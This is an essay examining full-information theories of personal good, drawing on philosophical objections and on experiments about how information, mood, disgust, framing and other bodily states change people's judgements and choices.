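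Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, a more empathetic advisor is closer to the person she wants to be, so she already has some reason to listen. This answers Rosati for people who have the right ideals, but not for a woman who is proud of her tactlessness. It also makes the advisor's authority depend on a motive the person happens to have, and her circumstances may have produced that motive too.

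Railton's second step also needs a standard. Shemmer compares an informed self with John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We can learn John's goals from this wish, but not what is good for his neighbour. If an informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual counterpart, we should conclude that he perversely wants the counterpart to suffer. More facts would not stop him from wanting this. We expect good advice from an informed self because we assume he has some good will towards the person he used to be.

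The natural repair is to count only the desires of an advisor who cares about the actual self. Shemmer objects that this is circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which is what the theory was meant to define. He makes the same objection to having the advisor leave out whatever the actual person wouldn't enjoy enough for it to be worth having, such as fancy wine for someone with an untrained palate, because that standard also relies on ideas of pleasure and well-being. Defining caring more thinly, as wanting the person to get what she wants, doesn't solve the problem, since she wants some things only because she lacks information. Correcting for this means going back to her informed self, whose advice needed a standard in the first place. Even if the circularity is harmless, the theory now depends on a motive, caring, as well as on information.

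Even an advisor who cares about the actual person may not give acceptable advice. Sobel suggests that an advisor who has known lives close to perfection might think, out of compassion, that the person would be better off dead, much as someone might view her own future after severe brain damage. He objects that this verdict may reflect the contrast with those near-perfect lives rather than how good or bad the person's own life is. An advisor who had known only miserable lives might find the same life enviable.

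Shemmer looks for a standard that doesn't mention well-being. He requires the advice to be reasonable and its justification to be visible to someone the actual person could reasonably trust. His test case is an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. This informed self then wants his actual counterpart to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the counterpart to do so merely because an informed self would like it. Shemmer concludes that an advisor can reasonably want us to want only what he could reliably give us grounds for wanting. This rules out many desires that come from the advisor's state rather than his knowledge. Shemmer thinks the result still falls short of the ordinary idea of a person's good, since something might be very good for someone even if nobody could convey adequate grounds for wanting it.

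Another way to restore the advisor's authority is to require less information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory in which a person knows everything she is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. The tactless woman would then learn only as much about her friends' discomfort as she could grasp without becoming someone else. But what a person can grasp depends on her temperament, her schooling and perhaps how tired she is. This account keeps the advisor close to the actual person because her state limits which facts she can learn, so two people who each knew all they could might never have the same information.

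### Motives that facts do not correct

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, opens with cases that make these theories appealing. He is thirsty and wants the liquid in a glass, but would stop wanting it if he learned that it was poison. He wants to see a man hanged, until he finds out that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases, learning more changes the desire and seems to improve it. But Loeb objects to limiting the relevant facts to the science of the person's day, as Brandt does, because what is good for someone would then depend implausibly on the century they live in. A smoker in 1880, for example, could have passed Brandt's test without ever hearing of lung cancer.

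In both examples, a false belief supports the motive, and correcting the belief removes the motive. Other motives don't depend on a false belief. A man who washes his hands forty times a day may know that they are clean, and someone may go on resenting a brother after learning that the brother did nothing wrong. Sometimes we can explain such motives by saying that the person doesn't picture the facts vividly enough, or would lose the desire if he rehearsed them often enough. When we can't, a defender of a full-information account has to say either that frequent hand-washing is part of the man's good or that something besides information disqualifies the desire. His informed self might want him to be free of the compulsion, but only if that self has escaped it or has other desires that oppose it.

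Depression is the most general case of this problem. Marta, a hypothetical amateur violinist who is depressed, knows how concerts go, what her friends are like and how much she used to enjoy both. She still thinks these things are worth having, but she has no desire for them. Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that despair or exhaustion can remove the desire for something without changing the belief that it is good.

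Depression could weaken a person's concerns in two ways, which some invented numbers help to separate. When Marta is well, an evening of music is worth 6 to her and an evening of television 3, and getting to the concert takes effort that she weighs at 2. She goes, because 6 − 2 is more than 3. Depression might divide the worth of everything she cares about by ten while the effort still weighs 2. Music is then worth 0.6 and television 0.3, so she still ranks music higher when effort is ignored, but she stays at home. A theory based only on how she ranks outcomes for their own sake would give the same answer as before. Depression might instead change her ranking, by lowering her concern for music far more than her concern for her children, or remove it, by reducing every weight to zero.

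This may be partly a failure of information. If Marta predicts that she would hate the concert but would in fact enjoy it, she has a false belief, and correcting it might help. But she could also correctly predict that she would enjoy it and still not want to go. A defender who says that she can't really appreciate the concert would need evidence besides her not wanting to go, as with Nadia and her neighbours.

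Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), treats such cases as failures of practical rationality. On his view, to judge something desirable is roughly to believe that one would want it for oneself if one were fully rational, so a person who makes this judgement without having the desire is irrational by her own standards. This fits Marta as long as she still thinks music is worthwhile. It also requires that the fully rational Marta isn't depressed. If she were, she might want nothing either, and Marta's belief that music is worthwhile would then be false. Marta isn't irrational by Railton's narrower standard, which rules out cognitive error and failure to take the means to one's ends. She has lost her ends, so she isn't failing to take the means to them.

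On Railton's standard, then, depression need not involve either kind of failure, so the advice Marta gets depends on whether her advisor is also depressed. The economist John Harsanyi thought a further condition was needed, and defined a person's rational wants partly by what she would prefer in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice", as the LessWrong summary quotes him. Rosati calls suitable conditions "ordinary optimal conditions", which Norlin explains as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Both definitions exclude the depressed advisor by specifying her mood.

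We can make a good case for this exclusion without assuming any independent truth about the worth of music. When Marta is well, she strongly objects to letting her depressed self decide what she should want. Her depressed self has no competing plan to defend, and may still believe that her well self is the better judge. This gives her well self a claim to authority that she would recognize in either state. Nadia's case is harder, because at thirty she has plans of her own. She might be dismayed to learn that a secure and cheerful version of herself would care less about the neighbours, while the secure Nadia might be sure that fear had narrowed her younger self's concerns.

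## Experiments that give people more information

Researchers can test how far information changes people's opinions by giving some people extra facts or arguments and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't get them. If the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference between their answers comes from the added information or from how the researchers presented it. These experiments give people only a little information, in anything from a few sentences to a weekend of discussion. Most also measure opinions about policies or particular acts, which depend on the consequences a person expects as well as on her values.

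### Facts about inequality

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 4,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Half answered questions about inequality and policy right away. The other half first used an interactive tool that showed where their household stood in the national income distribution and what it would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. This group also saw a chart showing faster growth in periods when top tax rates were high, and a slide explaining that the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, falls on only the largest 0.1% of estates.

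| Answer | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Inequality has increased | 74% | +12 points |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |
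| Usually trust the government in Washington | 16% | −3 points |

The information's effect on worry about inequality is about 36% as large as the difference between liberals and conservatives who hadn't seen it. Its effect on the preferred tax rate is only about 9% as large as the corresponding difference, and support for food stamps didn't detectably change. So people became noticeably more worried about inequality but, except on the estate tax, hardly changed their views on policy.

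The fall in trust may be one reason. Suppose a respondent thinks an anti-poverty programme would be worth 10 if it worked, and gives it a 50% chance of working, so its expected worth to her is 5. If the information raises the 10 to 12 but lowers the chance to 40%, the expected worth falls to 4.8, and she supports the programme slightly less although poverty now concerns her more. Kuziemko and colleagues tested this on new respondents. Asking people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout lowered their trust in government and their support for most anti-poverty policies, without changing their views on how much inequality there was. In another experiment, an appeal to empathy for families at the poverty line made people more likely to call poverty a serious problem but had almost no effect on their policy views. When the researchers also showed what government programmes provide for such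 families, support for most of the programmes rose.

Unchanged policy views are therefore poor evidence that people's values stayed the same. The greater concern about inequality is also poor evidence that their values changed, because someone who has always disliked inequality to the same degree will call it a more serious problem when she learns that there is more of it than she thought.

The estate tax is the exception, and Kuziemko and colleagues attribute this mainly to how badly informed people were about it. They ran another experiment with two versions of the slide. One stated in four dry sentences how few estates pay the tax. The other gave the same fact with a picture of a mansion and a remark that the tax can help "level the playing field". The dry version raised the share of people who knew the fact by 38 points, and the emotional version by 32. But support for raising the tax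 rose by 11 points after the dry version and 29 after the emotional one. This result comes close to demonstrating Velleman's objection to Brandt, that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them. The demonstration is imperfect because the remark about the playing field is also a short argument, and a defender of the information-only premise would count arguments as information.

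### Learning one's own rank

The interactive tool also showed people how their income compared with everyone else's. Karadja, Möllerström and Seim (2017) studied this kind of information separately in *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou?*. Most of the Swedes they surveyed thought they were lower in the income distribution than they were. The researchers told some respondents their true position, and those who learned they were richer than they had thought wanted less redistribution. Most of this change came from people who already leaned to the right and thought that taxes distort the economy and that success depends more on effort than luck.

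An earlier experiment by Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz (2013), which Kuziemko and colleagues summarise, found a similar effect among poor people. Most had overestimated where their income ranked, and those who learned their true rank became more supportive of anti-poverty policies.

Fixed values could explain both results. If a woman learns that she is richer than most people, she may conclude that redistribution will cost her money and oppose it as she would any other cost. But the news may also change how she feels about herself. In *Rank vs Income*, Moene, Barth and Finseraas use survey data from the United States and Norway to argue that income and relative standing have distinct and sometimes opposing effects on political demands. Income determines what people can buy, while standing affects their status, their economic vulnerability and whom they identify with. The news gives the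 woman no more money, but she may feel more secure or stop seeing the poor as people like her. If so, the change in her information, i, has also changed part of her state, s. The experiment measures only the combined effect of both changes on her opinion.

Full information would not remove this difficulty. Two fully informed people would know the same ranking of incomes but hold different places in it. If finding oneself near the top makes a person care less about people near the bottom, the two could agree on every fact and still care about different things.

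In the Swedish experiment, the same kind of news probably also moved right-leaning people further away from everyone else, since one would expect them to have wanted less redistribution to begin with. A defender of the information-only premise can point out that the people who reacted most had distinctive beliefs about taxes and effort. These beliefs are at least partly factual, so with enough evidence about them the two sides might react to their ranks in the same way, though nobody has run an experiment to test this.

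### Briefing and discussion

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together to discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. This is much closer to reflection than reading a slide is, because participants hear objections and have time to respond. In an early British example, participants spent a weekend with experts on crime and prison policy. According to Kuziemko and colleagues, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) found that the immediate effects were gone ten months later.

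Other effects of this kind have faded sooner. Druckman and Nelson (2003) found that the effects of an intervention on campaign finance disappeared within ten days. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) gave Dutch respondents information about economic aid to Bulgaria and Romania, and detected an effect after one week but not after two. But when Kuziemko and colleagues questioned people again after a month, 58% of the original estate tax effect remained, although only 145 of the 1,039 people in that round answered.

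If participants' opinions drift back after the weekend, that doesn't by itself count against the information-only premise, because they may have forgotten what they learned. Or they may have remembered the facts but lost the seriousness they felt about prisons during a weekend with others who shared it, which would be an effect of their state. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test what participants still know at the second survey, as well as ask what they think. If people who remember everything have returned to their old views, forgetting can't be the explanation.

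A lasting effect wouldn't necessarily bring people's views closer together, either. If everyone at the weekend becomes one point more lenient towards prisoners, the average moves by a point but the participants are as far apart as before. For the same reason, we can't tell from the average rise in concern about inequality whether liberals and conservatives moved closer to each other.

Even if more information narrows a gap, the gap may never close. Suppose two groups stand 4 points apart in how much they care about prisoners, and one weekend reduces this to 3. If each weekend removes a quarter of the remaining gap, it will shrink to 2.25, then to about 1.7, and eventually approach zero. But perhaps only half of the original gap came from missing information, and each weekend removes half of what is left of that part. The gap will then go from 3 to 2.5 to 2.25, and will never fall below 2.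 Both cases give a gap of 3 after the first weekend, so telling them apart would take several weekends with the same people, with a measurement after each.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Ethics classes give people moral arguments as well as facts. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,143 students in large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* Some discussion groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and discussed it for fifty minutes. These students could also watch a short film advocating vegetarianism in their own time. The other groups read and discussed an essay by Singer on giving money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries.

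Beforehand, Cokelet and Singer expected students who discussed meat to buy substantially less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, partly because philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more often than other professors but report eating about as much meat. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Campus dining receipts for 495 students showed that, among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat stayed at 52% for the other students but fell from 52% to 45% for those who had discussed meat, with no sign of rising again over the following weeks. But not all students entered the two kinds of group at random, and vegetarians led all the discussions of meat, so the arguments may not have been the only cause.

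A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), used discussion leaders with various diets and showed the film in about half of the groups. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Opinions also shifted in groups whose leaders said they ate meat. The share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, but hardly changed among students who weren't taking the courses. However, the researchers this time had receipts for only 113 of the philosophy students.

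The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases in the groups that saw the film and from 30% to 25% in the groups that didn't. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between the groups may be chance. If it isn't, the film changed what students bought without persuading more of them that meat is wrong. That would fit the first study, which found only a weak correlation (−0.13) between a student's opinion about meat and how much of it she bought.

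We still can't tell whether anyone's values changed. One student may have already cared about animal suffering and learned only that her lunch caused some. Another may have begun to care about pigs for their own sake. Both would give the same answer on the questionnaire and perhaps order the same vegetarian sandwich. Researchers could get better evidence by choosing students who already knew how farms treat pigs and asking how much they would give up to spare a pig that treatment.

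The essay on charity seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect. Students who read it were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that these students may have resented the challenge or understood more vividly how much they would have to give up. If the second explanation is right, better information made them less willing to make the sacrifice.

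Other evidence on meat suggests that such teaching changes behaviour less. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and others in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases but returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomized experiments with a twenty-minute documentary, which greatly changed what people intended to eat but did not change what they ate.

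The meta-analysis *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* pooled trials of many kinds of intervention. According to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*, attempts to reduce only red and processed meat had an effect size of 0.25, more than three times that of attempts to reduce all animal products. But people who give up beef may just eat more chicken, and many give it up for their heart health, so even the larger effect is little evidence of concern for animals. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both reviewers of the meta-analysis were critical overall. Jan (2025), one of the reviewers, objects in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* that, among other things, it left out small studies and relied heavily on guesswork to code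 effect sizes.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Students who spend fifty minutes on an argument have done little careful reflection compared with professional philosophers, who have spent years on it. Yet Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read a series of moral cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. Earlier experiments had found that irrelevant details affected people's moral judgements, but almost all of them had tested people without philosophical training, as a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, explains. Some philosophers had replied to those experiments that professional philosophers might be less easily swayed by how someone presents a problem.

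Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one story, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of it. When switching came first, 24% of respondents rated the two acts as morally equal. When pushing came first, 45% did, mainly because people judged switching more harshly if they had just read about pushing. The researchers asked half the respondents to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long, but the order of the stories influenced them no less.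 The order also had no detectably weaker effect on specialists in ethics or on philosophers who said their views on the problem were already stable.

Someone who rates switching first hasn't yet read about pushing, so this isn't quite a comparison of people with the same information. A later part of the questionnaire allows a better one. After reading both stories, respondents said whether killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them, which is roughly what philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. By then everyone who had read the same pair of stories had the same information, whatever the order. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order and 46% after the other, which would be a small case of path dependence. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance.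 So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' judgements of particular cases, but much weaker evidence that it affects the general principles they accept.

The wording of a problem had a larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with a 1 in 4 chance of saving everybody and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Some respondents read that the certain programme would save 200 people, and others read that 600 people would die under it. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the first problem they read was about people being saved, and 79% did when it was about people dying. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else.

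The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read such numbers as minimums, so that "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and a statement of how many will die means at least that many. The two wordings would then convey different information, and it could be rational to respond to them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the effect was no smaller among experts. They allow that some other rational explanation may exist. If none does, the same facts led most philosophers to refuse a gamble under one description and accept it under the other. The philosophers in both groups presumably cared about saving lives, but the wording changed how much risk they were willing to take to save more of them.

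## Experiments that change mood and bodily state

To find out whether a person's state affects what they care about, researchers need to change how people feel without changing the facts they have. Psychologists often use an incidental mood, one whose cause is unrelated to the question people then answer. For example, a woman who feels gloomy after a week of rain might be asked how wrong it is to keep a lost wallet. She learns nothing about keeping wallets from the rain, so if she judges more harshly than she would have in sunshine, her mood is the likely reason.

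It would still be unclear what her mood had changed. She may have come to care more about honesty. She may care about it as much as before but judge this one case more harshly. Or she may have the same opinion and mark a higher number on the form. It also matters whether she keeps the harsher view when the rain stops, because a change that lasts an hour would hardly affect what she would value after long reflection.

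### Reading a mood as evidence

Some questions, such as how satisfied you are with your life, are too big to work through. Schwarz (1989), in *Feelings as Information*, proposes that people answer them by asking themselves "How do I feel about it?" This shortcut is often sensible, since a life that is going badly tends to feel bad. But people can't easily separate the feelings their lives give them from the mood they were already in, so they may treat that mood as evidence about their lives.

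Suppose a woman would rate her life at 7 out of 10 on an ordinary day, and rain lowers how she feels by 2 points. Her rating is then

7 + w × (−2)

where w is how far she treats her present feeling as evidence about her life. If she takes the feeling at face value, w is 1 and she answers 5. If someone reminds her that it is raining, she may realize that the rain explains her gloom. Then w falls to 0 and she answers 7, although she feels no better. On a rival account, a bad mood brings bad memories to mind, and people judge their lives by whichever memories come up. Learning that the rain caused the mood wouldn't remove those memories, so it shouldn't change her answer.

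Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested the two accounts against each other. They had 61 students in a small, dark, soundproofed room describe in detail a happy or sad event from their lives. The students believed that the experiment was about memory for sounds. The experimenters told some students that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, told others that it had made earlier students elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects.

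Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recalled twenty years later that their ruse about the room worked the first time. Sadness lowered students' satisfaction with their lives less when they could blame the room, and more when they thought the room should have cheered them up. Biased recall can't easily explain the difference, because all the sad students had just gone over a sad memory. What the happy students had heard about the room didn't affect their answers. Schwarz and Clore had expected this, because people look for explanations of bad moods more than of good ones.

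In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on the first sunny days of spring or during a later spell of rain. She pretended to be calling from out of town, and in some calls she began by asking about the weather. On rainy days, people reported being less satisfied with their lives, but only if she hadn't mentioned the weather.

If this account is right, it helps defend the information-only premise. The woman on the telephone is mistaken about why she feels gloomy, and a true belief about the rain corrects the mistake. A fully informed person would know the cause of every mood she had, so moods that work this way would make no difference at i*. The objection works only if some mood changes what a person cares about even when she knows its cause.

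Satisfaction is also different from value. The woman may want the same things from life in rain and sunshine, and change only her estimate of how much of them she has.

Schwarz and Clore expect moods to mislead people more than emotions do. An angry person is usually angry about something in particular, so is less likely to mistake the anger for a reaction to something else. They suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into an irritable mood with no obvious cause.

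### Whether people rate their lives lower when it rains

The weather result has not held up well. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) discusses an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, in which the weather had essentially no effect on life satisfaction. Another survey, of a million Americans, found no effect either, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the time of year. Simonsohn also points out that the original effect was implausibly large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Other research puts the gap between people who married in the past year and people whose spouse died in the past year at about 1.5.

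In an email that Simonsohn describes, Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about people mistaking the source of a mood, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood. This is a fair point about the theory, because if ordinary weather hardly changes people's moods, the surveys would find no effect of weather even if people do treat their moods as evidence. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may be right. But the surveys are strong evidence against the simpler and better-known claim that people think worse of their lives when it rains.

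Other experiments have changed people's moods without changing their answers much. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, good and bad moods had little or no effect on how people described their work, health and personalities. A pleasant setting can also lower some ratings. In an experiment described in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, people sitting in a pleasant room rated their lives higher but their own housing lower than people in an unpleasant room did, presumably because a dormitory seems shabby next to a nice room.

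Moods may also change people's beliefs. In three studies of naturally occurring moods, *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* found that people tend to think events are more likely when the events match their mood. A happy person, for example, expects better weather. Similarly, a gloomy donor might give less to a charity because she expects it to waste her money, even though she cares about its work as much as ever.

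### Disgust and moral condemnation

Disgust seemed a promising way to show that feelings affect moral judgement, because people can feel it without thinking that anyone has done wrong. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes the early experiments. In 2005, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". They rated an action as more immoral when its description contained that word.

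Schnall and colleagues (2008) tried several other ways of inducing disgust. In one experiment, people in a room that smelled of "fart spray" judged various wrongs more harshly than people in a room with no smell. In others, people sat at a filthy desk, wrote about something disgusting they had come across, or watched a film clip of a revolting toilet. These three methods made judgements harsher only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

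Landy and Goodwin then combined 50 experiments, many of them unpublished. They expressed each result as d, the difference between the average judgements of the disgusted and comparison groups, divided by the typical spread of judgements within a group. If the spread is 14 points on a 100-point scale, a d of 0.11 is a difference of about 1.5 points. At that d, a random person from the disgusted group would be harsher than a random person from the comparison group about 53% of the time.

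| Experiments | Effect of disgust (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The correction relies on small experiments giving erratic results. If researchers published all of them, about as many would underestimate the true effect as overestimate it. Among the published disgust experiments, the small ones tended to give high results, which suggests that researchers left some low results unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard method that adds estimated results for the missing studies until the high and low results balance, and the effect disappeared after the method added ten studies.

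This correction involves guesswork, since small experiments could also show larger effects because they used stronger methods. But the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin could obtain suggest the same conclusion without any guesswork. The effect was strongest for disgusting tastes and smells, so a good test would use one of those.

In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated a 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz. In the original, which had 57 participants, a bitter drink had a very large effect on moral judgement (d = 1.09 compared with water). The replication combined 11 studies, in which 1,137 people drank a bitter herbal mixture, water or fruit punch and then rated the wrongness of six acts, such as a man eating his dead dog and a politician taking bribes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating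 was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch.

People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water. In one analysis of individual ratings, people were slightly harsher after the bitter drink than after water, but no harsher than after the punch, which hardly anyone found disgusting.

A defender of the disgust effect could say that these people knew why they felt disgusted and allowed for it, like the students who blamed the room. When asked, about 61% of those who had the bitter drink guessed at least part of the study's purpose, compared with 39% of those who had water. Schnall and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own pilot study, in which people put their arms into something slimy and judged no more harshly. But the people in the 2011 experiment also knew that they had just drunk something foul. If weak disgust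 can fail to change judgments because people barely feel it, and strong disgust because they notice its source, then any failure fits the theory unless researchers separately measure what people notice.

A related claim was that feeling clean makes people more lenient. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) repeated two experiments on this with the original materials. According to FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a crowdsourced list, the original experiments tested 40 and 44 people and found effects of −0.60 and −0.85. The repetitions tested 208 and 126 people and found effects of −0.01 and 0.01. More recently, *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* tested whether disgust alone could make harmless acts seem wrong. In experiments with 87 and 510 people, disgust did not affect judgements of harmless or wrongful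 acts.

The popular claim that a bad smell or a bitter taste makes people more moralistic goes well beyond the evidence. Even taken at face value, the early experiments measured only how harshly people rated particular acts while they were disgusted. Someone who rated shoplifting at 75 instead of 70 had not necessarily come to care more about property, and their rating is no evidence of what they would think the next day.

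### Amusement and the footbridge

Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, used comedy to put people in a good mood before asking them about a version of the runaway boxcar problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a footbridge. The comedy made people more willing to approve of pushing him. The explanation is that the thought of pushing the man causes brief horror, which amusement partly cancels, so the argument that five deaths are worse than one has more influence on their judgment.

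If that is right, people's values may not have changed. Someone might always have cared about both the five people and the one man, and have treated her horror at pushing him as evidence that it was wrong. A comedy would then mislead her about the footbridge much as rain might mislead her about how well her life is going. To show that she had come to value the man's life less, researchers would have to find the same shift in other cases, and find that it lasted after the amusement wore off.

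Later work suggests another explanation, that a good mood may make people more likely to go along with whatever thought the question prompts. People in a good mood were more willing to push when experimenters framed the decision as active, but less willing when they framed it as passive. Bad moods had the opposite effect in both cases. If amusement simply weakened people's horror at pushing, it should have made them more willing to push under either framing.

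The history of the disgust experiments is a reason to be cautious about small studies of this type until other researchers repeat them on a large scale. Researchers used to change the temperature of a room, the music or people's emotions and then ask a philosophical question. The philosopher Joshua Knobe says in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don't Have Much Impact on Judgments* (2024) that such changes usually have little effect on people's answers.

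### Sadness, anxiety and what people choose

Moods may have more effect on what people choose for themselves. Raghunathan and Pham (1999), in *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal*, had 83 students imagine one of three situations. In the sad one, their mother had suddenly died. In the anxious one, their doctor had called them in to hear urgent news, possibly that they had cancer. The third was an ordinary day. The students then compared two gambles, a 6 in 10 chance of winning 5 dollars and a 3 in 10 chance of winning 10 dollars.

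Both gambles are worth 3 dollars on average. If u(x) is how much winning x dollars is worth to someone, she should prefer the riskier gamble only if

0.3 × u(10) > 0.6 × u(5), or u(10) > 2 × u(5)

Someone who prefers a chance of winning 10 dollars to twice the chance of winning 5 has to value 10 dollars more than twice as much as 5. Raghunathan and Pham found that sadness shifted people towards the riskier gamble and anxiety towards the safer one, with the same pattern in choices between jobs. They argue that people usually become sad when they lose something, so sad people seek a reward to replace it. Anxiety usually comes with uncertainty, so anxious people try to avoid uncertainty.

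A similar finding has held up in at least one replication. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018) report in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* that sadness again raised the price people were willing to pay for things. A generally more negative outlook doesn't easily explain this, since it would lead sad people to offer less.

These results come closer to showing that a mood can change what people want, but they don't show that it changes what people value for its own sake. A sad woman may think, perhaps correctly, that a bigger win would cheer her up, just as extra money is more useful to someone who is ill. She would then be gambling to feel better, which she has always valued. Researchers could ask her on an ordinary day to choose a gamble for a time when she is sad. If she picks the riskier one, she agrees with the choice she makes when sad, and only her circumstances have changed.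 If she picks the safer one, and correctly foresees how she will feel, sadness has probably changed how she weighs the outcomes.

### Drugs, arousal and failures of prediction

Drugs can alter someone's state more directly than a story or a smell can. Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2010 that an antidepressant that boosts serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. The study measured judgements of particular dilemmas, so it doesn't show whether the drug affected how much people cared about the one person or the several others.

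An experiment like this could borrow the method used with the soundproofed room. Suppose 60% of people approve of sacrificing the one person after a placebo, and 45% do after the drug. Researchers could then tell half of the people who took the drug what it does. If approval among them returns to 60%, they had been treating a feeling as evidence and stopped when they learned its cause. If approval stays at 45%, the information made no difference, which would count against the information-only premise. It would still be worth asking the same people again a month later, when the drug has left their bodies.

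Sexual arousal is another strong influence. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein reported in 2006 that sexually aroused young men were more willing to take sexual risks, and to behave badly to get sex, than calm young men predicted they would be. The men were answering questions about what they would do, so the study did not measure their actual behavior.

Asking a person in one state what she wants done when she is in another gives answers that are harder to interpret if she can't predict what she will want. Suppose a student, Hugo, believes when calm that he would insist on a condom 95% of the time, but when aroused he would insist only 70% of the time. If he takes no precautions to restrain himself, he may not realize that he will need them, so their absence doesn't show that he approves of what he will do when aroused.

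Hugo's mistake is also a lack of information. A defender of a full-information account can say that the informed Hugo knows both the correct figure and how strong his desire will feel, much as Sidgwick's champagne drinker foresees the headache without feeling it in advance. But Hugo can know exactly how much he will want something without wanting it now. If he still cares more about the risk of disease than about the pleasure when calm, and still has the opposite preference when aroused and equally informed, better forecasting will keep his desire from surprising him but won't resolve the conflict between his preferences.

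The aroused Hugo may instead care about his health as much as before but think that disease is less likely. Or he may still rank safety above pleasure but fail to act on that ranking, like the dieter at midnight. If he is appalled the next morning, he doesn't endorse the preference he had the night before, which gives us the same kind of reason to discount it that we had for discounting the depressed Marta's lack of interest in music. But he is calm again by then, so his regret is also a judgment he makes in a particular state.

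### Conditions that last longer

The objection mainly concerns lasting conditions, such as Nadia's years of anxiety, but moods that fade within minutes are easier to study in experiments. Lasting conditions have more time to affect which friends a person keeps and what she gets used to, so we learn little about them when a bitter drink fails to change anyone's morals. Researchers can't ethically assign people to years of anxiety, and comparisons between people who already differ are much harder to interpret.

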